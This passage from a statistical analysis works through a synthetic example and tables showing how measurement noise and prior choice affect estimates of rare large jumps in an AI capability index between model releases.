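In the following series, that mixture is the true distribution, so the correct answer is 4.0%. One of the 12 true changes is a jump of 6 points, placed by hand. The other true changes and the errors come from the digits of π, transformed to resemble draws from normal distributions. To keep the calculation simple, each change has an independent error with a variance of 2, as if the evaluator had compared each pair of models on a fresh set of tasks. All values are in ECI points after subtracting drift.

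| Release | True irregular change | Error | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 6 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| 7 | −0.7 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| 8 | +6.0 | −0.2 | +5.8 |
| 9 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| 10 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| 11 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| 12 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

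No observed change exceeds 6 points, so estimating the probability of a larger one by counting would give zero. The next table gives the estimated chance of at least one true change above +6 in a year with seven releases. The standard deviation of ordinary true changes has a half-normal prior with a scale of 2 points. Two of the fits also allow potential jumps with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected share of releases with a potential jump is 2% under one fit's prior and 10% under the other's. The figures come from approximate numerical integration.

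| Assumption about true change | Prior alone | Noise ignored | Correct noise | Noise variance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no separate jumps | 6% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Potential jumps, expected in 2% of releases | 7% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Potential jumps, expected in 10% of releases | 12% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

Ignoring the noise raises the estimate in every row. Under the normal model, the estimate becomes 3.5 times as high, because that model has a single distribution and all the noise widens it. In the row with frequent potential jumps, the estimate rises by only about an eighth, because that model allows the 5.8-point change to be a jump and the other 11 to be ordinary, so noise in the ordinary changes has little effect on the tail.

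With the correct noise, the estimate ranges from 1.0% to 8.2% depending on the prior. Neither extreme is close to the true value of 4.0%, and we cannot tell from the 12 changes which prior is better. The naive normal estimate of 3.5% is close only because two errors cancel. Ignoring the noise makes the distribution too wide, and assuming a normal shape makes its tail too thin. Correcting the noise while keeping the normal distribution therefore makes this estimate worse.

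The estimated contribution from jumps also depends on the assumed spread of potential jump sizes. With a standard deviation of 5 points, 11.5% of jumps exceed +6, compared with only 2.3% when the standard deviation is 3. At the same estimated jump frequency, the smaller standard deviation would reduce the estimated contribution by about four fifths. A single observed jump contains little information about this spread.

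The same method gives a rough estimate for the ECI. It uses the 12 changes up to Claude Fable 5, the published noise and the two jump priors, and treats the errors in different changes as independent. When the data are included, the chance of a 6-point jump within a year, counting only the contribution from potential jumps, falls from 1.6% to 1.4% with the rare-jump prior and from 7.6% to 4.8% with the frequent-jump prior. The series contains no obvious jump, which is some evidence against frequent ones. But the two estimates still differ by a factor of more than three, almost entirely because of the choice of prior.
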